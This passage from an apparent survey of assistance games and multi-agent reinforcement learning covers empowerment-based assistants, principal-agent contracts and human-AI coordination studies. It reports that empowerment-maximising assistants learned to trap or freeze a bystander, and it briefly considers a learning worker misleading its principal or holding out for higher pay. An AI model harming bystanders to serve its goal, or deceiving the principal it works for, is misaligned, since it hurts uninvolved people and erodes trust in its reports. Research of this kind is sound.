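Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the state before the action is known, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

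Take an agent that can move in four directions or stay, and look one step ahead. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells. If the agent chooses uniformly, its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a cell with one exit, one action leads out and the other four leave the agent where it is, which gives

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The principal's empowerment is zero in a cell with no open exit. An assistant that removes a box blocking the only exit therefore raises the principal's empowerment to 0.72 bits without knowing why the principal might want to leave.

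Strictly, empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve. In the cell with one exit, this is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by leaving half the time. An assistant that doesn't know how the principal chooses its actions usually assumes the principal moves at random, which gives a lower bound on empowerment.

Calculating empowerment is impractical in large environments, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du and colleagues used the variance of the states the principal ends up in after moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures of choice, including the number of states the principal can reach and the entropy of those states. Myers and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate empowerment itself in larger environments.

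These measures can disagree about which situation is better for the principal. Suppose it ends up somewhere on a row of five cells:

| Measure | Any of the five cells, as it chooses | Either end, as it chooses | Any of the five cells, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of final position | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Number of cells it can reach | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Entropy of final position | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
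| Empowerment | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Variance is higher for the two distant ends than for five available cells. Of the four measures, only empowerment distinguishes a principal that chooses where to go from one that is moved at random.

None of the measures depends on whether the principal reaches its goal. An assistant that maximises them is most useful when the principal mainly lacks options, for example when it is trapped. Maximising them gives the assistant no particular reason to carry the right object to the right place.

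### What happens to a bystander

The early work on empowerment assumed that the assistant and the principal were alone, or that anyone else was an opponent. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander, an agent that the assistant isn't meant to serve. In their suite of gridworlds, Disempower-Grid, the principal and the bystander each independently earn 1 point for reaching their own goal. The two can share a goal cell, so neither has to lose for the other to succeed. Both follow fixed programs that plan the shortest path. The assistant sees neither goal and learns to maximise one of four measures for the principal: empowerment, variance, the number of reachable states or the entropy of those states.

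Yang and colleagues first tested it on four grids that they designed by hand:

| What the assistant can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It blocked a hallway with a box, shutting the bystander in |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the principal less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box by one cell, without having a body | It reduced the bystander's empowerment |
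| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It used the freeze more and more as training went on |

The bystander's empowerment fell on all four grids with all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant.

In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the principal just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. Its reward didn't include the bystander, so it had no reason to prefer this or to pull the box back afterwards.

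The assistant may gain directly from the harm it does by freezing a bystander, because it estimates the principal's empowerment by assuming that all agents move at random. Suppose the principal is in a cell with one exit, and a wandering bystander blocks it half the time. Moving towards the exit works only half the time, which reduces the principal's empowerment from 0.72 to 0.27 bits. Freezing the bystander away from the exit restores it to 0.72 bits. Yang and colleagues found that the principal's empowerment rose as the assistant used the freeze more, which fits this explanation, although they don't test it separately.

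A 2026 revision also includes a proof of a sufficient condition for harm. It applies to actions that raise the principal's empowerment and lower the bystander's, such as closing a hallway. If the assistant chooses these actions more often than a reference assistant does, and the resulting loss to the bystander is greater than any benefit from the rest of its behaviour, the bystander ends up worse off. For example, three extra closures that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits outweigh any accidental help of less than 0.6 bits. The result mostly follows from adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will learn to close hallways.

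### How common is the harm?

The revised paper also generates layouts automatically, but several choices affect how to interpret a count of harmful layouts. An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower, by any amount, than with the reference assistant, which acts at random. If an assistant had no real effect, noise in the estimates would still put the bystander below the reference in about half the layouts, so the baseline for the share of harmful layouts is roughly 50 per cent, not zero.

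The generator is also biased towards layouts in which this kind of harm is possible. It starts the principal in a cell with few exits and puts boxes next to it, so the assistant has something to gain by moving them. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander starts with a clear route that can be blocked. Yang and colleagues say the harm can occur even if the principal doesn't start trapped, but they acknowledge that it doesn't occur in every layout. It requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time.

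For comparison, the paper includes an assistant trained to help the principal reach its goal. This assistant is labeled "goal inference", but it is an oracle baseline, because its observations include the goal. Comparing it with the empowerment assistants can show whether knowing the goal reduces the harm to bystanders. An assistant that had to infer the goal could be wrong about it, and might then block the bystander without even helping the principal. Knowing the goal only removes the incentive to open up routes that the principal doesn't need, and doesn't give an assistant a reason to protect the bystander.

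In a different test by Yang and colleagues, the assistant that maximised empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. All the layouts had the same walls, boxes and starting positions as the hand-designed hallway grid, and differed only in where the keys and goals were. The assistant can't see the goals, and its estimate of empowerment doesn't depend on them, so it had nearly the same incentive to block the hallway every time. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. The test is good evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the principal and the bystander having conflicting goals, but it provides little evidence of how often the harm would occur on other grids.

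### Including the bystander

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the principal's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the other 48 per cent. If they grouped the layouts by their results, the separate significance tests mean little, but the overall improvement is still clear.

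The principal's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the principal, while the bystander's was significantly higher. The principal may still be better off than with no useful help. In one layout that the revised paper shows in detail, both agents had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues note that giving up some of the principal's reward to protect others might be better for society. That judgment depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve.

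Maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee the bystander's safety either. Suppose the principal and the bystander each have one exit, and the assistant can fully open the principal's surroundings only by closing the bystander's exit. Doing so raises the principal's empowerment from 0.72 to 2.32 bits, a gain of 1.60, and lowers the bystander's by 0.72. The total rises, so the assistant shuts the bystander in. Requiring that the bystander keep at least the empowerment it would have without the assistant would prevent this, but it would also rule out some useful help.

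The remedy also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with some inference about people's general goals or social norms. In the hallway grid, the assistant wouldn't need to know the bystander's exact destination. It would only need to know that the bystander probably wanted to leave the hallway, and to have a reward that gave weight to that goal.

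## What changes when the agent has interests of its own?

The assistants described so far lost nothing by helping, because their reward depended only on the principal's success or freedom of movement. A worker has its own preferences and serves the principal only if it gains by doing so. The principal therefore has to pay the worker, and choose the amount without seeing how hard the worker tries or what it would rather be doing.

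### The smallest payment that produces effort

When only the worker's effort is hidden, economists call this the hidden-action problem. The worker's action $a$ costs it $c(a)$ and leads to an outcome $o$ with some probability, and the contract promises a payment $b(o)$ for each outcome. Under the usual assumption of limited liability, no payment can be negative, which means that the principal can't fine the worker for a bad outcome. The principal looks for the contract that maximises

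$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^p(o) - b(o)\right]$$

where $r^p(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to it, given that the worker will choose the action that maximises $\mathbb{E}[b(o)] - c(a)$.

Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which effort costs the worker 0.8 points and produces a good outcome 90 per cent of the time. Without effort, the worker pays nothing and produces a good outcome 10 per cent of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9 points (about 1.56) to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing. Paying for bad outcomes would only reward idleness, so the principal offers an amount $b$ for a good one. The worker does at least as well by making the effort if

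$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$$

which means that $b$ must be at least 1. The following table shows the average results of paying more or less than that:

| Payment for a good outcome | Does the worker make the effort? | Principal's net gain | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.19 |

When the payment is exactly 1, the worker is indifferent, and Ivanov and colleagues follow the convention that an indifferent worker does what the principal prefers.

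The worker keeps 0.1 points even though the principal pays as little as it can. If the principal could see the effort, it would pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6. The principal could also keep 0.6 if fines were allowed, by paying 0.9 for a good outcome and charging 0.1 for a bad one. The worker would then average zero whether or not it made the effort. The worker therefore keeps its 0.1 only because the principal can't see its effort and can't fine it.

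Overpaying the worker by 10 per cent reduces the principal's gain by 0.09 points, but underpaying by 10 per cent reduces it by 0.43 points, because the worker stops trying. A principal that has to estimate the right payment should therefore err on the high side.

### When one task leads to another

On a grid, the worker's action also affects where it will be next and what it can earn there. Let $W_{\text{good}}$ and $W_{\text{bad}}$ be the worker's expected future gains after a good and a bad outcome. The smallest payment that produces effort in the example is then

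$$b = 1 - (W_{\text{good}} - W_{\text{bad}})$$

The principal can pay less now if success leads to better-paid work, but has to pay more if failure does. For example, a worker that expects to gain 0.3 points after failing and 0.1 after succeeding needs a payment of 1.2.

In the two-step version, both outcomes lead to a second task with the same costs and probabilities. The worker gains 0.1 points from the second task either way, so the principal still has to pay 1 at each step. Over both steps, the principal gains 1 point and the worker gains 0.2.

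The principal could do better by threatening to pay nothing at the second step if the first outcome is bad. Success would then be worth 0.1 points more to the worker than failure, and a first payment of 0.9 would be enough. Ivanov and colleagues calculate that the principal would gain 1.04 points, but they count the unpaid second step as worth nothing to the principal. Even an idle worker produces a good outcome there one time in ten, so the correct figure is about 1.06.

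The threat only works if the worker believes it. After a bad first outcome, the principal would gain 0.5 points by paying for effort but only 0.16 by carrying out the threat. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's policy is the best response to the other's from every state onwards, including states reached by bad luck. They add that threats are risky while agents are still learning, because a worker that fails by mistake would trigger a punishment that harms both sides.

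### Solving the two problems in turn

If the principal's contracts are fixed, the worker faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and if the worker's responses are fixed, so does the principal. Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with any set of contracts, such as one that pays nothing.
2. Find the worker's best response to every possible contract in each state, assuming that the principal will follow its current policy later.
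3. Find the principal's best contracts, given those responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

No steps follow the last step of an episode, so the algorithm finds the right contract for that step in the first round. In the second round, it can then find the right contract for the step before, and so on back to the start. For an episode of $T$ steps, the algorithm finds an equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. It may never converge if episodes have no end.

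When the environment is too large to solve exactly, two neural networks estimate the Q-values. The principal's network estimates what each of the worker's actions would be worth to the principal after payment. A separate calculation then finds the cheapest contract that makes the worker choose the best of these actions.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this on three randomly generated decision trees, each with 1,023 states. The worker chose between high and low effort in each state, and the best contracts induced high effort in about 60 per cent of states. The trained principal aimed for the right action in about 90 per cent of states and earned only about 2 per cent less than the maximum, so most of its mistakes were probably in rare states or ones where the choice made little difference. The worker in this test always responded perfectly to the contract, which favours the principal.

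### Workers with hidden skills and preferences

A principal may see every move a worker makes without knowing the worker's abilities or preferences. In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager to offer contracts to such workers on two grids. Unlike the managers that only assign control, this one has to persuade workers by paying them. Each contract names a goal and a bonus, which the manager pays only if the worker reaches the goal.

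On the first grid, Resource Collection, four workers can collect ten items of four types. Each worker values its preferred type at 1 point and the others at 0. The manager earns 3 points for each item that a worker collects under a contract, minus a bonus of 1 or 2. There are three settings:

- **S1.** Each worker can collect up to three types, including its preferred one.
- **S2.** Each worker can collect only one type, which may not be its preferred one.
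- **S3.** Each worker can collect only one type, and its preference changes at random in every episode.

A worker pursues the goal for which its own value plus any bonus is highest, which makes the smaller bonus unreliable:

| Assigned type | Bonus | Value of the assigned goal to the worker | Value of its best alternative | Manager's net gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
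| Preferred | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, if the worker takes the job |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A bonus of 1 for another type only matches the value of the preferred type, so whether the worker takes the job depends on how its program breaks ties. A manager that pays 2 every time avoids this problem but can earn at most 10 points from the ten items. A manager that knows the workers' preferences can save a point whenever a worker can collect the type it prefers.

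The manager also has to learn what each worker can do, because workers don't consider their own skills when they accept contracts. A worker in S2 may accept a contract for its preferred type, walk to the item and fail to collect it. The manager then pays no bonus but loses the worker's time.

The second grid, Crafting, adds a chain of tasks. Eight workers gather raw materials, turn them into intermediate items and then make finished items, each worth 10 points to the manager. The manager earns rewards only from finished items, so three contracts with a bonus of 2 each would put it 6 points behind before it earned anything. Each worker prefers to gather one kind of material and can craft only one kind of item.

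A manager that has never seen a finished item has little reason to keep paying for materials. Shu and Tian therefore added a warm-up phase to Crafting, in which the networks train as if bonuses were free. This resembles the penalty curriculum in Goal Cycle, which kept penalties low until the agent had learned what it could gain by exploring.

### What the manager needed to learn

Shu and Tian's manager keeps a performance history for every worker, made up of estimates of the probability that the worker will finish a given goal within a given time for a given bonus. After each contract, the manager updates the estimate to 90 per cent of its old value plus 10 per cent of the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Ten successes in a row raise an estimate from 0 to 0.65. A recurrent network called the mind tracker combines this history with the worker's recent moves and trains by predicting the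 worker's next action.

The manager learned about as much as one that Shu and Tian told each worker's true skills and preferences. It also outperformed every version with a component removed, though the importance of each component depended on the task:

- Without the training to predict workers' actions, the manager did much worse in the harder settings, especially S3 and Crafting. In S3, a worker's past preferences say nothing about its current one, so the manager has to infer its goal from how it moves.
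- Shu and Tian's manager normally predicts future achievements and future bonuses separately. In Crafting, a version that predicted only the final net reward received hardly any useful training signal.
- A version that identified workers from their recent paths instead of their performance histories learned very slowly in Resource Collection and learned nothing in Crafting. A worker's path depends on the jobs it has been given, so it may show little about what else the worker can do.

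The manager's method of exploration mattered too. A manager that explores in the ordinary way, by occasionally taking a random action, can change a worker's contract before the worker finishes. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this at each step, a ten-step job finishes without interruption only 35 per cent of the time. Shu and Tian's manager gives some workers a random goal and keeps it unchanged for the whole episode, so a failure is better evidence of the worker's abilities. When they replaced three-quarters of a team every 2,000 episodes, this manager adapted quickly, while one that explored in the ordinary way never reached a comparable reward.

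The workers were much more predictable than people would be, because each followed a program that took the shortest path to the nearest suitable item. Replacing up to 20 per cent of their actions with random ones made little difference to the manager's reward, but with much more randomness, the team in Crafting might never finish an item. Adding walls reduced the reward most in S3, where detours made it harder to tell which item a worker was heading for.

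Shu and Tian also tested 40 workers trained by reinforcement learning. The manager took longer to learn but eventually did about as well as with programmed workers, so it didn't need workers that follow shortest paths. But these workers had learned from randomly chosen bonuses, without a manager to influence, so the test doesn't show that the manager could handle workers that try to influence its offers.

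### A dilemma over coins

Two agents with separate rewards can do badly together even if neither works for the other. A sequential social dilemma is a multi-step game in which agents that each pursue their own reward earn less in total than they could by cooperating. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. If the blue agent takes a red coin that the red agent would have collected, it gains 0.2 points and reduces the total by 0.8.

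Ivanov and colleagues added a principal that tries to maximise the agents' total reward, or welfare, by paying them to cooperate. They also wanted cooperation to be each agent's best choice regardless of what the other does, so that two learners would not settle on a worse equilibrium. They illustrate the difference with a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, in which each agent earns:

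| | Other agent defects | Other agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| This agent defects | 2 | 4 |
| This agent cooperates | 0 | 3 |

If the principal pays each agent 1 point when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting from mutual cooperation. But mutual defection is still stable, because an agent that cooperates alone earns 0 instead of 2. If the principal also promises 2 points to an agent that cooperates alone, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. When both cooperate, the principal pays only 1 point to each agent, a total of 2 points for a welfare of 6.

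In the Coin Game, the principal recommends an action to each agent at every step and pays the agent for following it. After training the principal, Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents from scratch under its payments. On the seven-by-seven grid, these agents reached about the same total welfare as agents trained to maximise it directly. The principal paid them slightly more than 30 per cent of that welfare, and they followed its recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states.

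The comparison scheme had the same budget but spent it by a fixed rule. Whenever one agent earned a point, the other received a payment of slightly more than 0.3 points. Welfare was significantly lower under this rule, though Ivanov and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a plot.

A rough calculation shows that a constant share can be too large or too small. Suppose the blue agent is next to a red coin. Taking it earns 0.2 points, while leaving it earns 0.3 if the red agent collects it. If the red agent is sure to do so, a share of 0.2 would have been enough, so 0.3 is more than necessary. If the red agent would get there only half the time, leaving the coin is worth 0.15 on average, which is less than the blue agent would earn by taking it.

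The learned payments did not work as well on an easier three-by-three grid with 20 steps, where the new agents fell short of the best welfare and did no better than under the constant share. The payments were too small, because the agents could earn 5 to 10 per cent more by departing from the principal's advice. Adding a further 10 per cent of welfare to the payments solved the problem, but the constant share still fell short with the same increase. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the cause was a shortcut in training, where each simulated agent followed either all the advice in an episode or none of it, while real learners could follow some of it.

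The principal in the Coin Game sees both agents' actions and can pay for them directly. The experiment therefore tests payments in a social dilemma but leaves out the hidden effort that made the earlier example difficult.

### Contracts between the agents

The agents can also make contracts without an outside principal. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts. If every other agent accepts, the contract transfers reward between the agents whenever its conditions apply. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. Under a contract, agents can still take any action, but they can't avoid the transfers it requires.

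In one example, two agents choose between cooperating and defecting, and the contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. The rewards below are for one agent, before and after they sign:

| | Other cooperates, before | Other cooperates, after | Other defects, before | Other defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
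| This agent defects | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |

Before the contract, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2 points. After it, cooperating is always better by 0.5 points, so both cooperate and lose only 1. Each agent therefore has a reason to sign, and the fine changes their behaviour without anyone paying it. Ivanov and colleagues' principal cannot use such a fine, because limited liability lets it reward cooperation but not fine defection.

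Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents see the whole state and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. That reward can be divided very unequally. In the example, the proposer could demand 1 point for signing, which would leave it with 0 and the other agent with −2, the same as the other agent would have had without a contract. Allowing two agents to make proposals doesn't solve this and can even prevent the highest total, because an agent may use its own proposal to put itself in a stronger position to refuse the other's.

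The experiments tested contracts on grids with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if an agent removes waste from a river. Removing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contract gives an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece it removes, and those points come from the other agents. In Harvest, apples grow faster when there are more apples nearby, and the contract takes up to 10 points from an agent that eats an apple where few others are nearby.

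With many agents, an ordinary learner often chose a poor contract, probably because the agents hadn't yet learned how to respond to a good one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training. They then fixed the agents' behaviour in the game and trained only the decisions to propose and accept contracts.

This method gave a higher total reward than separate training in every version of Cleanup and Harvest except Harvest with two agents, where the grid was large enough for the agents to avoid each other and a contract had little conflict to resolve. The method also matched or exceeded a single controller that chose every agent's actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the controller had trouble learning too.

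The designers decided that the contracts should depend on waste in Cleanup and sparse apples in Harvest, so the agents only had to choose a number. Ivanov and colleagues' principal has to learn when to pay as well as how much, which is harder but requires less knowledge of the game. However, their comparison with a constant share does not show that learned payments beat a well-written contract, because a constant share is much cruder than the rules in Cleanup and Harvest. In the Coin Game, for example, a fine of slightly more than 0.2 points for taking a coin of the other agent's colour would remove the direct gain from doing so, and no fines would be charged if both agents obeyed.

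### Who keeps the gain?

A higher total says little about who benefits. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, gave the two agents in a Coin Game different hidden skill levels, which scale the reward they get from each coin. At every step, the principal offers both agents the same share $\alpha$ of what they collect and keeps the rest. An agent that accepts incurs a fixed cost $c$. If the agents collect $S$ points in total and $n$ of them accept, the combined gain of all parties is

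$$(1-\alpha)S + \alpha S - cn = S - cn$$

The share drops out, so changing it only moves wealth between the parties unless it also changes what the agents do.

Tłuczek and colleagues compared several principals over five training runs each. Two of them had an extra term in their reward, for either the agents' total output or an equal distribution of wealth. The equality score below is 1 minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means that everyone has the same amount:

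| Principal | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest party | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 18.0 | 0.952 |
| Maximises its own wealth | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.200 |
| Always gives the agents two-thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.947 |
| Also values the agents' output (best setting) | 43.0 | 6.9 | 0.852 |
| Also values equal wealth (best setting) | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.992 |

The principal that maximised its own wealth nearly destroyed the source of that wealth. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that such a principal tends to offer barely enough to cover the agents' costs, which leaves the agents little reason to explore or improve. They also had to make every principal learn more slowly than the agents, because otherwise it could cut the agents' share to zero before they had learned to refuse bad offers.

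The principal that valued equality achieved the most equal division and produced as much wealth as the fixed two-thirds share. But the agents would have been better off without it. They earned 44.6 points between them with no principal. The equality principal raised the total by less than 1 point, to 45.5, but this was split almost evenly three ways, so the principal received about a third and the agents were left with about 30 points. Even the poorer agent lost, because it had 18.0 points without a principal, and no party could have averaged more than about 16 with this one.

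Results were more favourable in a second environment, where agents gather and trade resources, build houses, and can't see each other's possessions. Without a principal, total wealth was 171.0 and the poorest party's wealth was 63.0. The best principal that valued equality raised these to 306.4 and 75.5. The improvement depended heavily on how much weight the principal gave to equality. With ten times the weight, total wealth was 152.3, less than without a principal. Results also varied widely between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

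### When payments are not free

Ivanov and colleagues exclude payments when they measure welfare in the Coin Game. This is reasonable if a payment only moves money from one party to another, but raising the money may also have a cost. In the single-task example, effort increases the combined gain of principal and worker from 0.16 to 0.60 points, and the principal pays an average of 0.9 points for that effort. If raising each point wasted more than about half a point elsewhere, the contract would do more harm than good.

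The principal in the Coin Game tries to keep payments low, but it weights welfare ten times as heavily as payment, so it would pay up to 10 points to raise welfare by 1. The 30 per cent figure is an estimate of the payment needed for full cooperation, and a principal with a tighter budget might prefer to pay for less cooperation.

### Learning from a worker that doesn't bargain

In Ivanov and colleagues' method, the principal trains with simulated workers and calculates the smallest sufficient payment from their Q-values, which a real worker would probably keep private. The new agents in the Coin Game kept their Q-values private, but they had the same preferences as the simulated ones, so the payments still suited them.

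A real worker may have different costs from the one the principal trained with. Suppose the principal in the single-task example trains with a worker whose effort costs 0.8, and then hires one whose effort costs 0.9. The new worker needs a payment of 1.125 to make an effort, but the principal offers 1, so the worker makes none. The principal gains 0.06 points instead of the 0.39 it could have gained by offering 1.125.

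A principal can do without private information by trying different contracts and observing the results. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests this outside gridworlds, with a language model as the worker on maths problems. Over 3,000 episodes, the principal chose among 21 possible shares and ended up close to the theoretical best. However, the worker was already trained and stayed fixed, so it could not adapt to the principal's learning.

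A worker that keeps learning might find that misleading the principal increases its reward. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which agents do this by misreporting or by causing misleading observations. Shu and Tian's Resource Collection grid would give a worker a clear reason to try. A programmed worker collects its preferred items for a bonus of 1. If a learning worker refused until the manager offered 2, it would gain an extra point on every later item, and the manager's profit on each would fall from 2 points to 1. If the worker expected to collect five items afterward, it could give up two preferred items while holding out, worth 2 points each with the bonus, and still come out 1 point ahead.

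## Do the results hold with people and in larger environments?

Nearly all the partners described so far were programs, and many had trained alongside the agents they played with. A person acting as the principal has not trained with the assistant and may move in ways it has never seen. Woodward and colleagues tested their assistant with human principals in Experiment 4, the version of their game with lemons, plums and colour pictures.

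### People as principals

They recruited ten people who didn't know the research and paired them with the ten trained assistants. Each person played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, in a random order. The average scores were:

| Team | Joint reward | Collected by the principal | Collected by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
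| Person and assistant | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 0.1 | none present |
| Person alone | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | none present |

The assistant added 0.7 points to the trained principal's score and 0.4 points to a person's. Without the assistant, people collected fruit about as well as the trained principal did, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they scored lower than the trained principal when the assistant helped.

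In 12 per cent of the games with a person, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without these games, the average rose to 4.7, statistically indistinguishable from the trained pair's 4.6. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinate as well with people as with trained principals, but sometimes fail to infer what a person wants.

The averages also give a rough picture of the games they left out. If a team scores 4.7 in 88 per cent of its games and 4.2 overall, its average in the remaining games is

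$$\frac{4.2 - 0.88 \times 4.7}{0.12} \approx 0.5$$

The same calculation gives about +3.6 for the person and −3.1 for the assistant. The person therefore played almost as well as usual, while the assistant picked up about three pieces of the wrong fruit. Compared with playing alone, a person gained 0.9 points when the assistant inferred the right fruit and lost about 3.3 when it inferred the wrong one. On these figures, an assistant that was wrong in more than about 21 per cent of games would leave people worse off than playing alone.

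Leaving out the bad games shows where the team lost points, but the person playing can't tell in advance which games to skip. By the time she sees the assistant take the wrong fruit, the team's score has already dropped. She can therefore expect 0.4 points from the assistant rather than 0.9.

The comparison with the trained pair also favours the people, because Woodward and colleagues seem to have kept all of the trained pair's games, including any in which that assistant chose the wrong fruit. Some of the remaining games may have had layouts that made the person's goal easy to infer and the fruit easy to collect.

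### What ten participants can show

Woodward and colleagues tested the change in each participant's score, so differences in skill matter less. They report more than 99 per cent confidence that the assistant helped. With ten people, an average gain of 0.4 points passes a two-sided test at that level only if the standard deviation of the individual gains is at most about 0.39. At that limit, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. The experiment is good evidence that these assistants help people at this game, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

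The 12 per cent failure rate doesn't show whether the people or the assistants caused the failures. If each assistant played with only one person, a pair that did badly might have had a person whose moves were unclear or an assistant that interpreted them poorly. Twelve per cent of 200 games is 24 failures, or two or three per person if they were spread evenly. If most of them came from a few pairs, some people would have done better alone.

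Ten pairs are also too few to show that the assistants coordinate equally well with people. The scores of 4.7 and 4.6 did not differ significantly, but the real difference could still be a few tenths of a point, which is as large as the total benefit a person gets from the assistant.

### Why a stranger misreads the signals

Woodward and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistant had learned to interpret the principal it trained with. Their clearest example is the habitual first move in Experiment 2, which went in different directions in different training runs. The move is a convention, a meaning or habit that agents trained together rely on.

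Agents trained together can learn conventions that fail with new partners. Suppose two agents earn 1 point if they choose the same one of four directions and nothing otherwise. All four directions are equally good, so chance early in training decides which one a pair settles on. Each trained pair then earns 1 point. If each direction is equally likely to become the convention, two agents from different runs match a quarter of the time and earn 0.25 on average. Testing agents only with their training partners would not reveal this problem.

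One remedy is to train the assistant with many principals that have settled on different directions. No fixed first move then works with all of them, so the assistant does better by watching where the principal goes and following a step later. Woodward and colleagues suggest training with populations of agents for this reason, but they didn't test it.

Another remedy is other-play, which Gessler and colleagues tried in OvercookedV2. It discourages arbitrary choices during training. Suppose the agents can also wait, and earn 0.9 points if both do. A pair trained together has no reason to wait, because it can earn 1 point by moving. But waiting is the only option that stands out, so two strangers can both choose it without agreeing beforehand.

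### Cooking with people

Much of the evidence about people comes from the game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced the research version of the game to compare two ways of training a partner. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, which is called self-play, and others trained with a model that imitated human players.

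The self-play agents did very well with each other, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents designed to play with it. A study with real people found the same but weaker pattern. This is expected because the human model only approximates how people play, so testing with it probably overstates the advantage of training for it. The improvement came from agents that adapted to what the person was doing.

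Carroll and colleagues found a similar result with a planning algorithm, but only when they gave it the exact model of the human it was playing with. A planner can therefore lose its advantage if its model of its partner is wrong.

Later work prepared agents for a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents, including one called CoMeDi that had trained for several conventions, with 25 people. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher only with CoMeDi. The evidence for this is modest, because the p-value was 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the study compared several agents.

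The paper also examined whether CoMeDi did well because it had found a convention that people use or because it had experienced more situations. Of 5,000 observations from its games with people, 2,349 (47 per cent) fitted one particular convention with a probability above one half. In the rest, no convention was that likely, so knowing the right one can't be the whole explanation. Gessler and colleagues found that familiarity with more situations greatly improved play with unfamiliar agents in the original Overcooked, which also supports the second explanation.

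Training with varied partners helps only if some of them share the person's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of partners by a method called FCP ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

Adding more partners that make onion soup wouldn't solve this, however much their routes and habits differed. If an assistant gives tomato soup a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the person puts in the pot. The paper therefore recommends including partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score. In assistance-game terms, the pool has to vary the principal's goal as well as its conventions.

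An agent can also learn about its partner during play, as in *CooT* (2025). In its human study, each participant plays one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens. This design measures how well a person and an agent play together when they first meet, but gives the person little time to get used to the agent.

### Running the experiments online

Human studies take much more work than simulations, which is one reason researchers run fewer of them. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two free tools intended to make human studies easier. CoGrid is a library for building gridworlds, based on MiniGrid, that supports several agents. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns a gridworld into an online experiment with instructions, a waiting room, surveys and data collection.

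CoGrid can run the same environment in two modes. The fast mode ran 1,024 copies of Overcooked at a combined 5.6 million steps per second on one graphics card. The slower mode works in a web browser and runs at about 450 steps per second, which is fast enough for human players. Researchers can therefore train an agent quickly and then have people play in the same environment.

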